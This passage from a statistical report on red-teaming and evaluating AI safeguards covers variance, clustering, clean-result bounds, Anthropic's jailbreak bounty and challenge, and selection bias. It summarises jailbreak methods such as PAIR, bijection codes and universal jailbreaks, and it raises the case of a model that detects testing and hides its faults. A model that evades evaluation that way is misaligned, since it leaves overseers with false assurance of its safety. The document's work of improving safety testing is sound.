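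Setting the temperature to zero did not make the runs repeatable. Temperature controls how random a model's choice of words is, and at zero the model should always choose the likeliest one. But small rounding differences can change the choice when two words are nearly tied. Bjarnason and colleagues found that two attempts at the same task often diverged within the first few percent of their text, and the agent could then pursue a completely different solution.

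Reporting only the best run hides how much the runs vary. *SaaS-Bench* (2026) tests agents that operate business software. On one of its office tasks, a Claude Opus model and a Qwen model each scored 0.80 on their best of three runs, but Qwen's other two runs scored well below that.

Judge models can also give different verdicts on the same text. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) compared 6,474 pairs of verdicts, each pair from sending a judge the same text twice at temperature zero. In 4.7% of the pairs, the judge changed its verdict on whether the attack had succeeded. At that rate, rerunning the judge on 20 outputs would change about one label. They therefore had the judge label each response five times and took the majority verdict.

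In one experiment, results varied more because of the attack's random search than because of the judge. Two sets of the judge's majority verdicts on identical responses had a correlation of 0.93, while pairs of separate attack runs on the same 100 requests, with no safeguard in place, had an average correlation of 0.62.

### When repeating items stops helping

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula that separates the luck in the choice of items from the luck in the answers. Suppose a test has n independently chosen items and the team runs each one K times. Write x for the true success rate on an item and σ² for the variance of a single result on that item. The variance of the overall score is then

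Var(score) = (Var(x) + E[σ²] / K) / n

Var(x) measures how much the items differ in difficulty, and E[σ²] is the average of σ² over items. Repeating items reduces only the second term, while adding items reduces both.

In Miller's example, the true success rates on the items are spread evenly between 0% and 100%. Then Var(x) is 1/12 and E[σ²] is 1/6. Running each item twice cuts the variance by a third and running it four times cuts it by half, but no number of repeats can cut it by more than two thirds. For a team with 20 items, the standard errors are as follows:

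| Runs per item | Total runs | Standard error with 20 items | Standard error if every run used a new item |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 11.2 points | 11.2 points |
| 2 | 40 | 9.1 points | 7.9 points |
| 4 | 80 | 7.9 points | 5.6 points |
| 10 | 200 | 7.1 points | 3.5 points |
| No limit | No limit | 6.5 points | 0 points |

After about four runs per item, more repeats add very little. Eighty runs on 80 different items are more informative than 200 runs on 20 items.

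How soon repeats stop helping depends on the items. If a method always succeeds on some items and always fails on the rest, the average variance within items, E[σ²], is zero and a second run adds no information. A repeat is as informative as a new item if every item has the same true success rate, because the variance between items, Var(x), is then zero.

A team can estimate how much repeated runs would help by running the method twice on the same items. For pass-or-fail results, the correlation between the two runs estimates f, the share of the variance that comes from the items. However many times the team repeats the runs, the standard error can't fall below √f times its single-run value. In Miller's example f is 1/3, so the standard error can fall by up to 42%. With Alotaibi and Ahmed's value of 0.62, it could fall by at most 21%.

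Miller advises against lowering the temperature to remove the noise in the answers. Suppose the model has to answer true or false, and its chance of being right on each question is spread evenly between 0% and 100%. At temperature zero, it will always be right on the questions where that chance was above half and always wrong on the others. The noise within each question disappears, but the variance between questions, Var(x), triples from 1/12 to 1/4, and repeats can no longer reduce the total variance. Lowering the temperature can also change the average score. In a second example, where the chances are spread evenly between 1/3 and 1, it rises from 67% to 75%.

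Miller recommends reporting scores with the ordinary standard error, a practice that Bowyer and colleagues criticise when the test is small. Their disagreement doesn't affect the variance formula, which holds for any number of items.

The formula doesn't account for luck in the search for a prompt. Some methods run a single search and then use the resulting prompt on every item, so a lucky search raises the score on all the items together. To average out that luck, the team has to run the search again from the start, because adding more items or more answers per item won't do it.

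### Clusters and effective sample size

The formula also assumes independent items, so it understates the uncertainty when items come in clusters, such as several wordings of one prompt. Miller's correction adds up how strongly results within a cluster move together:

SE²(clustered) = SE² + (1/n²) × Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)

Here sᵢ is the score on item i and s̄ is the average score. The sum covers every pair of different items in the same cluster, counting each pair in both orders. If items in a cluster tend to be above or below average together, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows.

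The effective sample size is the number of independent items that would give the same precision. It equals the actual number of items divided by the square of the ratio of the clustered standard error to the ordinary one. Miller computed both standard errors for Anthropic models on three public tests. DROP and RACE-H ask several questions about each passage, and MGSM has 250 mathematics problems, each in ten languages.

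| Test | Questions | Clusters | Clustered SE / ordinary SE | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 3.05 | about 1,030 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 1.88 | about 710 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 1.10 | about 2,890 |

RACE-H loses little to clustering, while DROP loses almost nine tenths of its apparent size.

When all clusters have the same size m, and f is the correlation between results in the same cluster, a simpler formula gives nearly the same answer:

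effective sample size = n / (1 + (m − 1) × f)

One record in the first section consisted of four prompts in five wordings each. If results on two wordings of the same prompt have a correlation of 0.6, the 20 runs give about as much information as 20 / (1 + 4 × 0.6), or about 6, independent runs. A rough correction is to use 6 instead of 20 in the Wilson formula. For an observed rate of 30%, this widens the interval from 15–52% to 8–67%.

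The formula also applies to repeats, since repeated runs of one item are a cluster too. At Alotaibi and Ahmed's correlation of 0.62, ten runs on each of 20 items (200 in total) give about as much information as 30 independent runs.

Miller's clustered standard error works only with a fair number of clusters. Bowyer and colleagues tested it on simulated data with five questions per cluster, and when there were only a few clusters, its intervals still contained the true value too rarely. A Bayesian model did much better. It gives each cluster its own true rate, scattered around the overall rate, and estimates the amount of scatter from the data, so the number of successes in a cluster follows a beta-binomial distribution. Bowyer and colleagues provide short code for this model.

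### Sixteen findings from one seed

Automated red-team methods often depend on a random seed, the number that starts a program's sequence of random choices. *Go-Explore adapted for AI Red Team Testing* (Bhatt, Wood and colleagues, 2026) compared two versions of a search algorithm that differed in how they decided whether two situations were the same. Both versions were run against GPT-4o-mini with the same five seeds. Findings per run ranged from 0 to 16. One version averaged 1.8 findings (standard deviation 1.3) and the other 4.6 (standard deviation 6.0).

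The second version averaged 4.6 findings over five runs and the first averaged 1.8, a difference of only about one standard error. The difference also comes entirely from the run with seed 42, which produced 16 of the second version's 23 findings. The other four runs averaged 1.75, almost the same as the first version.

Findings within a run also tend to come in groups, probably because a search that reaches a productive area triggers several alerts there. If findings arose independently at an average of 4.6 per run, the standard deviation would be about 2.1, far below the observed 6.0. The sample size is therefore five runs for each version, however many findings those runs produced. Each finding is also only an alert, and Bhatt and colleagues estimate that 70% to 90% of alerts were false alarms.

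Several other comparisons in the same paper used only seed 42. In one, Bhatt and colleagues changed how the search scored its progress, and the findings fell from 16 to 1, which they describe as a 94% collapse. Since the other seeds averaged 1.75 findings without the change, changing only the seed might have produced nearly the same drop. The scoring change may still be harmful, but testing it on the luckiest seed was bound to make it look worse.

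Bhatt and colleagues suggest that the average settled after three or four seeds in their experiment. They acknowledge that they added the seeds in only one order, without confidence intervals, and they advise other teams to check for themselves. If removing one run lowers an average from 4.6 to 1.75, the average has hardly settled.

### A conclusion that lasted for two runs

Alotaibi and Ahmed asked whether different safeguards on a model tend to fail on the same harmful requests. If they do, using several together adds less protection than their separate records suggest. But some requests are easier than others, so even two runs of one attack on an unprotected model tend to succeed on the same ones. They therefore used the correlation between two such runs as the baseline and checked whether any of 21 pairs of safeguards exceeded it.

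On Llama 2, the first two runs gave a baseline of 0.504, and no pair exceeded it, which agreed with the earlier finding on another model, Vicuna. Comparing a third run with each of the first two gave baselines of 0.237 and 0.171, which lowered the average to 0.304. Eight pairs now exceeded the baseline, one of them by 0.211. Because the baseline estimates differed by as much as 0.333, the experiment could no longer support a conclusion either way.

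The attack succeeded on only about 15 of the 100 requests on Llama 2, so a few requests changing from success to failure could change the correlation a lot. On Vicuna it succeeded on about 74, and the three baselines were much closer together, at 0.658, 0.637 and 0.564. In the third run, five pairs were above the average on Vicuna too, but by at most 0.026, and the original conclusion still held.

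Two runs give one estimate of how well runs agree and no indication of how much that estimate varies. Three runs give three estimates, though these are not independent because each run is used in two of them. A third run is therefore worth more than its share of the budget when a conclusion depends on how repeatable a method is.

### When the items run out

More runs cannot make up for a test that has too few items of the relevant kind. AISI estimates each model's time horizon, which is the length of cybersecurity task the model can complete 80% of the time. Task length is measured by how long a human expert would take. For the strongest models, the estimate depends on the longest tasks, and AISI's set has only six that would take an expert eight hours or more.

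Mythos Preview completed all six long tasks on every attempt. GPT-5.5 did the same on five of them, and on the sixth once AISI removed a limit on how much text the model could process. Further attempts at these tasks would almost certainly succeed too, so they would add little. But if the six are a random sample of long tasks, the exact 95% confidence interval for the share of such tasks that Mythos Preview can complete runs from 54% to 100%. AISI says that a larger sample might include long tasks that are harder or easier for models than these six.

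Without failures, AISI also cannot tell at what task length the model would begin to fail, so it reports very wide upper error bars for both models. The task lengths are uncertain too, because AISI has timed human experts on only a few of the six tasks and relies on estimates for the others. Narrowing the error bars would take new tasks, including some longer than the current maximum of 12 hours, and experts with the time to attempt them.

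## What it means when a red team finds nothing

A red team finds nothing when none of its attempts causes a failure, meaning a harmful output from the model. If one of the safety team's ten methods caused no failures in 20 runs, its observed failure rate would be 0%, but its true rate could still be well above zero.

### The rule of three

If each run has a chance p of producing a failure and the runs are independent, the chance that all n runs are clean is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

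(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3 / n

If a red team finds no failures in n independent runs, the 95% upper bound on the true failure rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 60 clean runs, the true rate could still be about 5% (the exact figure is 4.9%). After 20 it could be 14%, and getting the bound down to 1% takes about 300 clean runs. These bounds are one-sided, and the two-sided exact 95% interval for 0 failures in 60 runs reaches slightly higher, to 6.0%.

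The rule also assumes that the judge catches every failure. If it misses a third of them, as one automated judge did with biology jailbreaks, 60 clean verdicts put a bound only on the rate of failures the judge detects. The bound on all failures rises from 4.9% to about 7.3%.

### Why sixty runs are rarely sixty trials

If the 60 runs were 12 prompts in five wordings each, with the same correlation of 0.6 as in the earlier example, they would be worth about 18 independent runs, and the bound would rise to about 15%. The team can't estimate this correlation from a clean record, because every result in it is the same. They have to estimate it from another test in which some attacks succeeded, or assume a pessimistic value.

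Attackers who learn as they go create a bigger problem, because their prompts aren't independent trials. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, argues that an expert who sends a hundred prompts, adapting each to the last answer, has completed one trial. A second trial means starting again with a different person or random seed and carrying nothing over. If all hundred prompts fail, a team that counts them separately would report an upper bound of 3% on the success rate, but the bound from one trial is 95%.

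Published figures can leave it unclear whether failures were counted by prompt or by response. Kaur's example is the model card for Anthropic's Claude 2, which reports a harmful response on 4 of 328 prompts. The testers sampled five responses to each prompt, but the card doesn't give the number of harmful responses. Readers therefore can't calculate the share of responses that were harmful, which is more relevant to users because they receive individual responses.

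Even if the runs are independent, finding no failures puts an upper limit on the failure rate only for the kind of prompt the team tested. Kaur compared two popular benchmarks of harmful requests with 9,089 queries from ordinary users. Requests within the benchmarks resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the users' queries. The benchmark requests may still resemble real attacks, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks to compare them with.

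### How far a clean result should move belief

An upper bound doesn't reflect what the team believed before the test. Kaur's paper, a July 2026 preprint from the research arm of the security company APIsec, works out how much a clean result should change that belief.

She starts with two hypotheses. The model's failure rate is either an elevated rate p or an acceptable rate, which in her main examples is half of p. The likelihood ratio is the chance of a clean result under the first hypothesis divided by its chance under the second:

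likelihood ratio = [(1 − p) / (1 − p/2)]^n

Multiplying the prior odds of the elevated rate by this ratio gives the new odds. A ratio of 1 would leave them unchanged, and a ratio of 0.1 would cut them tenfold. To find how many clean prompts it takes to multiply the odds by some target τ, set the ratio equal to τ and solve for n:

n = ln(τ) / ln[(1 − p) / (1 − p/2)] ≈ −2 ln(τ) / p

If the elevated rate is 1%, it takes 458 clean prompts to cut the odds of that rate tenfold, which would lower a team's estimate of its probability from 50% to 9%. If the elevated rate is 0.1%, 520 clean prompts (the size of AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests) multiply the odds by only 0.77, which lowers the estimate from 50% to 44%. Such a short test will probably be clean under either hypothesis, so a clean result is weak evidence for choosing between them.

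| What a clean result would do | Prompts needed if the elevated rate is 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halve the odds of the elevated rate | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 |
| Put the 95% upper bound below the elevated rate | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 |
| Cut the odds tenfold | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 |
| Cut the odds a hundredfold | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 |

How far a team needs to lower the odds that a model is unsafe before releasing it depends on the stakes. If releasing an unsafe model would do 100 times as much harm as an unnecessary delay, and the team starts at even odds, those odds must fall a hundredfold before release is the better bet.

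Kaur defines the evidential ceiling as the largest factor by which one result from a fixed testing budget can change the odds. With 100,000 prompts, a clean result can't halve the odds if the elevated rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000. She doesn't claim that any particular kind of harm is that rare, but where one may be, she advises developers to rely on other evidence instead of a larger benchmark.

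Readers can check the algebra by hand, and Kaur calls it elementary and traces it to a 1983 medical statistics paper. The inputs are more open to dispute, because the failure rates and the choice of half the elevated rate as acceptable are both assumptions. If the acceptable rate were zero, the tenfold cut at 1% would take 230 prompts instead of 458.

Her claim that a clean result can be stronger evidence than a single failure also needs care. At an elevated rate of 1%, she calculates that a clean run of 520 prompts carries 1.4 times as much evidence as a run with one failure. But her own formulas show that both results favour the acceptable rate. The elevated rate predicts about five failures in 520 prompts and the acceptable rate predicts between two and three, so a single failure is closer to what the acceptable rate predicts.

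### Choosing a method whose silence is informative

The same calculation works for a whole red-team campaign. Let u be the chance that the campaign succeeds against an unsafe model and s the chance that it succeeds against a safe one. Kaur measures the evidence from one clean campaign in bits, where each bit halves the odds that the model is unsafe:

bits per clean run = log₂[(1 − s) / (1 − u)]

If a red-team method succeeds on 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones, a clean run provides 3.17 bits of evidence that the model is safe, which cuts the odds that it is unsafe ninefold. Starting from even odds, that leaves a 10% chance that the model is unsafe. If the method instead succeeds on 85% of safe models, a clean run provides only 0.58 bits and leaves a 40% chance. A fixed benchmark would need roughly 4,400 clean prompts to provide as much evidence against an elevated rate of 0.1% as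 one clean run with the first method provides against the model being unsafe.

Kaur invented these rates for illustration. They show why a high attack success rate on past targets is a poor reason to choose a method if the team wants to learn from a clean result. A method that succeeds on half of unsafe models and 1% of safe ones gives about 1 bit of evidence per clean run, more than the 90%-and-85% method, despite its much lower success rate. Each success also multiplies the odds that the model is unsafe by 50, compared with only 1.06 for the 90%-and-85% method.

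False alarms and mild test requests inflate a red-team method's score. They also make its clean results less informative, because the method then records successes even against safe models, so those models come up clean less often.

### Estimating the two rates

To estimate u, the team needs a positive control, which is a model it knows to be unsafe, such as one with a planted fault. It then estimates s by running the method on comparable models without the fault. This rate is harder to measure because someone first has to establish that those models are acceptable. If the team knows only that s is below some limit, it can put that limit into the formula to get a cautious value for the strength of the evidence.

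A method's success rates on unsafe and safe models will usually be estimated from only a few models of each kind. Suppose it succeeds on 9 of 10 unsafe reference models and 1 of 10 safe ones. A clean run then provides an estimated 3.17 bits of evidence that a model is safe. But the 95% Wilson intervals run from 60% to 98% for the unsafe models and from 2% to 40% for the safe ones. If the true rates are 60% and 40%, a clean run provides less than 0.6 bits.

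The reference models must also behave like the real target. If the target detects the test and hides its faults but the reference models don't, the measured value of u will be too high and a clean result will look stronger than it is.

Kaur reports that laboratories often build reference models but almost never publish how often their methods succeed on those models. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) published something close to the pair of rates she asks for. They built classifiers, which are separate models that monitor a chatbot's inputs and outputs and block dangerous content. After people attacked the system, the researchers reran a random tenth of the prompts on several versions of it. About 16% of these prompts succeeded on a model with no safety training, about 14% on a model with ordinary safety training, and 0.5% on a model with classifiers checking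 both its inputs and outputs.

By Kaur's formula, a clean result on one such prompt gives about 0.24 bits of information for telling the untrained model from the one with both classifiers, but only about 0.03 bits for telling apart the two models without classifiers. The value of a method's clean results depends on which two systems the team is trying to distinguish. A release decision usually involves distinguishing a guarded system with a serious gap from one without such a gap, and Sharma and colleagues didn't measure that pair. Measuring it would probably require deliberately planting a gap in the safeguards.

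### A clean record and the public test that followed

The attacks in that experiment came from one of the largest red-teaming exercises with published results. Anthropic wanted to know whether anyone could find a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that gets detailed answers to nearly all the harmful questions in a field. It recruited participants through HackerOne, which runs programmes that pay outsiders to report security flaws.

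Anthropic invited 405 of 800 applicants, chosen for their available time, red-teaming experience and ethical judgement. Sharma and colleagues estimate that 183 took an active part, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and the classifiers blocked them at least three times. Participants had ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and a report could earn up to $15,000. An answer counted if its score for harmful detail was at least half that of a typical answer from an unrestricted model. Participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417. These figures may be too high because they rely partly on participants' own reports.

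None of the 113 reports answered all ten questions, though nine answered more than six. When Sharma and colleagues counted only answers as detailed as the unrestricted model's, no report answered more than five, and the best participant answered six across all their reports. More than 30 reports answered the easiest question and four answered the hardest. Many of the best-scoring reports exploited weaknesses in the scoring, so their scores probably overstate how useful their answers would be to a criminal.

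The record is clean only because success required a universal jailbreak. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) objected at the time that a jailbreak that worked on some of the questions would already reveal a worrying gap. Anthropic said it used the stricter definition because building such a weapon takes many steps, and a non-expert would need reliable help with nearly all of them.

One report at first seemed to answer everything. Sharma and colleagues excluded it after tracing it to a deployment error that kept sending text for a short while after a classifier had flagged it. Excluding it is reasonable in a test of the classifiers, but a real attacker could have used the error.

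The public test ran from 3 to 10 February 2025 and had eight levels with one question each, according to HackerOne's *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*. An unofficial web summary of Anthropic's announcement, also called *Constitutional Classifiers*, reports 339 active participants and more than 300,000 interactions with the system. The defences held for five days, but four people eventually got through all eight levels, and Anthropic judged that one of them had found a true universal jailbreak.

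The public test's result is compatible with the first red team finding nothing. If each of the first team's 183 active participants counts as one independent trial, up to 1.6% of such people might succeed even though none did. In the public test, 1 of 339 participants (0.3%) found a universal jailbreak and 4 (1.2%) passed every level. At a true rate of 0.3%, a team of 183 would find nothing 58% of the time. Even at 1.2%, it would find nothing about 11% of the time.

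The two tests differed in more than size, so this is only a rough check. VentureBeat's *Anthropic claims new AI security method blocks 95% of jailbreaks* reported that the public test covered only chemical weapons. That test may also have used different classifiers, since Sharma and colleagues had meanwhile trained a second version on rules about chemical weapons. The first version was too strict for normal use because it refused about 44% of ordinary traffic. The second raised the refusal rate by only 0.38 percentage points.

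The first record can also be measured in hours. If successes arrive at random over time, finding no universal jailbreak in about 3,000 hours is compatible with a rate of up to one per 1,000 hours of attack, which is 25 people working full-time for a week. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports tests of a later system in which no attack in more than 1,700 hours got answers to all eight questions at an unguarded model's level of detail. By the same reasoning, that allows up to one success per 570 hours. This system refuses only 0.05% of real traffic, so its record is for a system that people could actually use.

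The first record justified some confidence. Established universal jailbreaks that work on models without classifiers were missing from the successful reports, which suggests that the classifiers had stopped them. But there was good reason to expect that some universal jailbreak existed. Anthropic acknowledged in its *Constitutional Classifiers* announcement that researchers had described such attacks more than ten years earlier and that it knew of no fully robust deep-learning model in production. If the prior odds were 20 to 1 in favor of a weakness, a clean result that cut them ninefold would still leave a 69% chance that one existed.

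### Forecasting failures from a small budget

The rule of three gives the highest plausible failure rate, which may be far above the true rate. Two papers try to forecast the true rate using differences between prompts, which a simple count leaves out.

*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses 100 attempts on each of 159 harmful requests to forecast how many would succeed at least once in 1,000 attempts. The simple approach takes each request's observed success rate as its true rate, so it forecasts that a request with no successes in 100 attempts will never succeed. By the rule of three, that request's true rate could be as high as 3% per attempt, which would make a success within 1,000 attempts almost certain.

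Feng and colleagues instead assume that the requests' true rates follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0% and 100%, and estimate its shape from all the requests together. The share of requests that still hold then falls as a power of the number of attempts:

share holding after N attempts = share holding after n attempts × (n / N)^α

The exponent α comes from the fitted distribution and is small when many requests have success rates close to zero. If 20% of requests have had no successful attack after 100 attempts and α is 0.3, about 10% will still have had none after 1,000.

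The test covered 12 combinations of attack, target model and judge, with 10,000 real attempts per request to establish the right answer. The forecasts were off by an average of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for the simple approach. (The paper's introduction gives 1.25, but the 12 errors in its results average 1.66.) The largest error was 6 points, and nine of the 12 forecasts were too low, which is the more dangerous kind of error for a safety team.

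The Beta distribution passed a test of fit in 9 of the 12 cases, but it implies that every request will succeed given enough attempts. If the model would never comply with some requests, the success rate will level off below 100% and forecasts for very large budgets will be too high. You can't distinguish a request that never succeeds from one that succeeds once in 10,000 with only a hundred attempts. And if no request succeeds during the small test, the best fit is a success rate of zero at every budget, so the method doesn't help when a red team finds nothing.

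In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) can make a forecast from tests that found no failures because they measure how close each prompt came to causing one. They usually calculate the probability that the model would give one particular harmful answer to each prompt, which requires access to the model's word probabilities. They transform each probability p into a score, −log(−log p), and fit a straight line through the ten highest scores to see how the score rises as prompts get rarer. They then extend the line to forecast the score of the worst prompt in a much larger set.

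The researchers used tests of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast how likely the worst prompt in a set of 10,000 to 90,000 was to elicit dangerous chemical or biological information. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time. It was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. In a smaller test that used actual sampled answers, they correctly predicted in 75% of cases whether the worst prompt would cause a failure more than half the time.

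Jones and colleagues also used the forecasts to choose between two models for writing red-team prompts, one better and one cheaper. Choosing by forecast gave the more productive use of a fixed budget in 63% of 223 comparisons, compared with 54% for always making the more common choice. When the two options differed more than a hundredfold in the probability of their best prompt, the forecasts were right 79% of the time. The forecasts are therefore some help to a team choosing a method before it has seen any successes, but they add little when the options are close.

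The line is based on only ten prompts, so a different small test could give a noticeably different forecast. Jones and colleagues checked forecasts for sets up to about a thousand times larger than the test, but a deployed model may handle billions of queries. Their method also assumes that later prompts come from the same source as the tested ones. Feng and colleagues' forecasts similarly hold only for the same attack, target, judge and kind of request, so neither method accounts for an attacker who invents a new approach.

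## Why the best past score overstates the winner

The intervals and bounds so far apply to a method that the team picked before seeing its results. If the team instead looks at ten records and picks the one with the highest score, good luck probably contributed to that score, so the score and any interval built around it tend to be too high. Economists call this the winner's curse, after auctions in which the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the prize.

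### Ten equal methods

Suppose all ten of the safety team's methods have a true rate of 30% and the team runs each one 20 times. Each observed rate has a standard error of 10.2 points. If the luck in the scores is independent and roughly follows a bell curve, the highest score will on average be

expected top score = p + κ × SE

where κ depends only on the number of candidates. For ten candidates κ is 1.54, so the expected top score is 30 + 1.54 × 10.2, or about 46%. An exact calculation with the binomial distribution also gives 46%, and it puts the lowest score at about 15%. The team would typically see one method that looks three times as good as another, although all ten are equally good.

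| Candidates, all with a true rate of 30% | κ | Expected top score, 20 runs each | Expected top score, 80 runs each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 36% | 33% |
| 5 | 1.16 | 42% | 36% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 46% | 38% |
| 20 | 1.87 | 49% | 40% |
| 50 | 2.25 | 53% | 42% |

Most of the overstatement comes from the first few candidates. With 20 runs per candidate, going from two candidates to ten raises the expected top score by 10 points, and going from ten to fifty raises it by only 7 more. Quadrupling the number of runs per candidate halves the overstatement.

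Running every method on the same items also helps, because an easy draw of items then raises all ten scores together rather than helping one method win. If half of the noise variance is shared, the expected top score falls from 46% to 41%. The shared luck could still make the whole group look better or worse than it is.

### Streaks and hidden candidates

Some records are a series of right or wrong calls, such as an evaluator's predictions of whether a model's safeguards will survive their first month in public. An evaluator who guesses, with a 50% chance of being right each time, has a 1 in 32 chance of getting five out of five. Among J such evaluators, the chance that at least one gets a perfect score is 1 − (31/32)^J, which is 47% for 20 evaluators.

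| Candidates | At least one guesser is right 5 times out of 5 | At least one method with a true rate of 30% succeeds in 10 or more of 20 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6% | 9% |
| 5 | 15% | 22% |
| 10 | 27% | 39% |
| 20 | 47% | 63% |
| 50 | 80% | 91% |

A perfect streak is still evidence of skill, but how convincing it is depends on how common skill is. Suppose one evaluator in 20 is right 90% of the time and the rest guess. A skilled evaluator has a 59% chance of getting five out of five, about 19 times a guesser's chance, but there are 19 guessers for each skilled evaluator. An evaluator with a perfect record therefore has about a 50% chance of being skilled.

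The last column of the table shows the multiple comparisons problem. A method with a true rate of 30% has a 4.8% chance of scoring 10 or more out of 20, so a team that had tested only that method could call the result significant at the usual 5% level. With ten such methods, the chance that at least one scores this high is 39%. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of comparisons, so each of ten methods must be significant at the 0.5% level. This requires at least 13 successes in 20, because 12 just misses the threshold.

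The number of comparisons should include every result that could have been the headline. A team that scores ten methods on five kinds of harm and reports the most striking figure has made 50 comparisons.

Hidden candidates are trials that someone ran and never reported. Suppose one contractor tests a single method and gets 9 successes in 20, while another tests ten methods and reports only the best, which also got 9 in 20. Their records look the same, but the second is what you'd expect from ten methods with a true success rate of 30%. The buyer therefore has to ask how many methods, versions, random seeds and judges the contractor tried, including the abandoned ones. Chen and colleagues do report that their winning safety fix was the best of roughly 150 scores. If 150 fixes were equally good and their scores independent, the top score would be about 2.6 standard errors too high.

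### The optimizer's curse

Smith and Winkler (2006) described this problem for decision analysis in *The Optimizer's Curse*. They argued that a company that always chooses the project with the highest estimated value will, on average, get less value than it estimated, even if its estimates are unbiased before it chooses.

Smith and Winkler illustrated this overstatement with three options whose estimates all have a standard error of 1. If the options are equally good, the winner's estimate is on average 0.85 too high. The further apart their true values are, the more often the best option wins and the less luck it needs. The figures below come from Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction, which fixed an error in the original simulation.

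| Gap between neighbouring options, in standard errors | Average overstatement of the winner, in standard errors | Chance that the winner is the best option |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 0.4 | 0.78 | 50% |
| 1.0 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2.0 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3.0 | 0.07 | 98% |

With 20 runs each, three methods with true rates of 20%, 30% and 40% are each about one standard error from the next. The team would pick the best one about 73% of the time and overstate the winner's rate by about 5 percentage points. The original 2006 paper gave the overstatement at this gap as 0.22 standard errors, less than half the corrected figure, so the overstatement shrinks more slowly than that version implied as the gap between methods widens.

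### Adopting only what looks better

A team usually adopts a safety fix only if it scores better than the current system. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) shows that this additional filter adds bias even when there is only one candidate.

In the paper's example, a change makes things worse by exactly one standard error. Measurements of its effect are right on average, but the team adopts the change only if random error makes it look like an improvement. This happens about 16% of the time, and the measurement is then on average 1.53 standard errors too high. If the standard error is 10 points, the team adopts a fix that makes things 10 points worse and believes it made them about 5 points better. This bias grows as the typical proposal becomes more harmful.

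Hu and Tang tested the idea on language models that rewrite their own instructions. In each round, a Qwen model received four examples of its failures and wrote four new versions of its instructions. The version with the best score on a small selection set replaced the current one if it scored higher. They also measured the results on 600 separate items. The first round usually improved on a one-sentence starting instruction. In later rounds, only 4% to 39% of the rewrites were real improvements.

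For changes adopted in the first round using 16 selection items, the measured gains were on average 9.1 points too high, close to the formula's prediction of 9.0. The average overstatement was 3.2 points with 64 items and 0.1 with 256, compared with predictions of 3.8 and 1.3. Although the averages at 16 items matched closely, the formula made large errors in both directions on individual tasks. On one task the overstatement was 12.9 points against a prediction of 7.0, and on another it was 1.9 against 5.9, but each result came from only a handful of adopted changes.

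The loop could show large gains without making real progress. Hu and Tang restarted it from instructions that already worked well, using 16 selection items and four random seeds. The reported gains were 12.5 points at sorting questions by type and 14.1 points at sorting bank customers' queries. On the separate items, accuracy fell by 2.2 points on the first task and didn't change on the second. Some of the gap between the reported gains and these results comes from reusing the same 16 items every round, which is a form of overfitting.

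Stricter rules for adopting a change did not improve the final results. One rule picked a winner on half of the selection items and adopted it only if it also won on the other half. With 16 items, this rule finished an average of 1.6 points behind the simple rule, a difference that could be due to chance. A conventional significance test did clearly worse on question sorting, by 7.4 points for a smaller model and 12.3 for a larger one, because it rejected real improvements as well as false ones.

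Scoring the first and latest instructions on 64 items that the loop had never used gave a better estimate of how much the loop had gained. It removed the average bias and cut the typical error in the reported gain from 15.5 points to 5.7, which is still about as large as a typical gain. All the tasks had clear right answers and none concerned safety, so the amounts of bias and error may differ for safety fixes, but the same selection happens whenever a team keeps the changes that score well.

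### The best variant of an attack

A single published attack can also be the best of many candidates. Most jailbreaks have settings, such as template wording or the number of rounds, and a paper may report only the settings that worked best. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (Maple, Kumar and Tapwal, 2026) proposes that papers report the success rate of every variant tested, along with two summary measures.

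The Variant Sensitivity Measure is the share of the best variant's success rate that disappears when you average over all the variants:

VSM = (best rate − mean rate) / best rate

It is 0 if all variants do equally well and close to 1 if only one works. Union Coverage is the share of prompts on which at least one variant succeeds.

Maple and colleagues tested nine variants of PAIR, an attack in which a second model repeatedly rewrites the prompt. The variants combined three templates with one, two or three rounds. They also tested 36 variants of bijection learning, in which the attacker teaches the target a letter-substitution code and then asks the harmful question in that code. They used the same 100 harmful requests to test every variant.

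| Attack and target | Best variant | Mean of all variants | VSM | Union Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR, Mistral-7B | 69% | 39.7% | 0.43 | 88% |
| PAIR, Qwen3-0.6B | 75% | 51.6% | 0.31 | 93% |
| Bijection, Mistral-7B | 81% | 15.9% | 0.80 | 100% |
| Bijection, Qwen3-0.6B | 52% | 7.1% | 0.86 | 85% |
| Bijection, Llama 3.1 8B | 17% | 2.7% | 0.84 | 43% |

The best rate can reflect a real advantage even when VSM is high. With three rounds against Mistral-7B, the PAIR templates scored 53%, 55% and 69%, an average of 59%. If all three had a true rate of 59%, we would expect the best to score about 63% on 100 prompts. So luck could plausibly explain about 4 points of the winner's 10-point lead over the average, and the rest is more likely a real difference. Much of PAIR's VSM comes from including one-round versions, which an attacker with time for three rounds would never choose.

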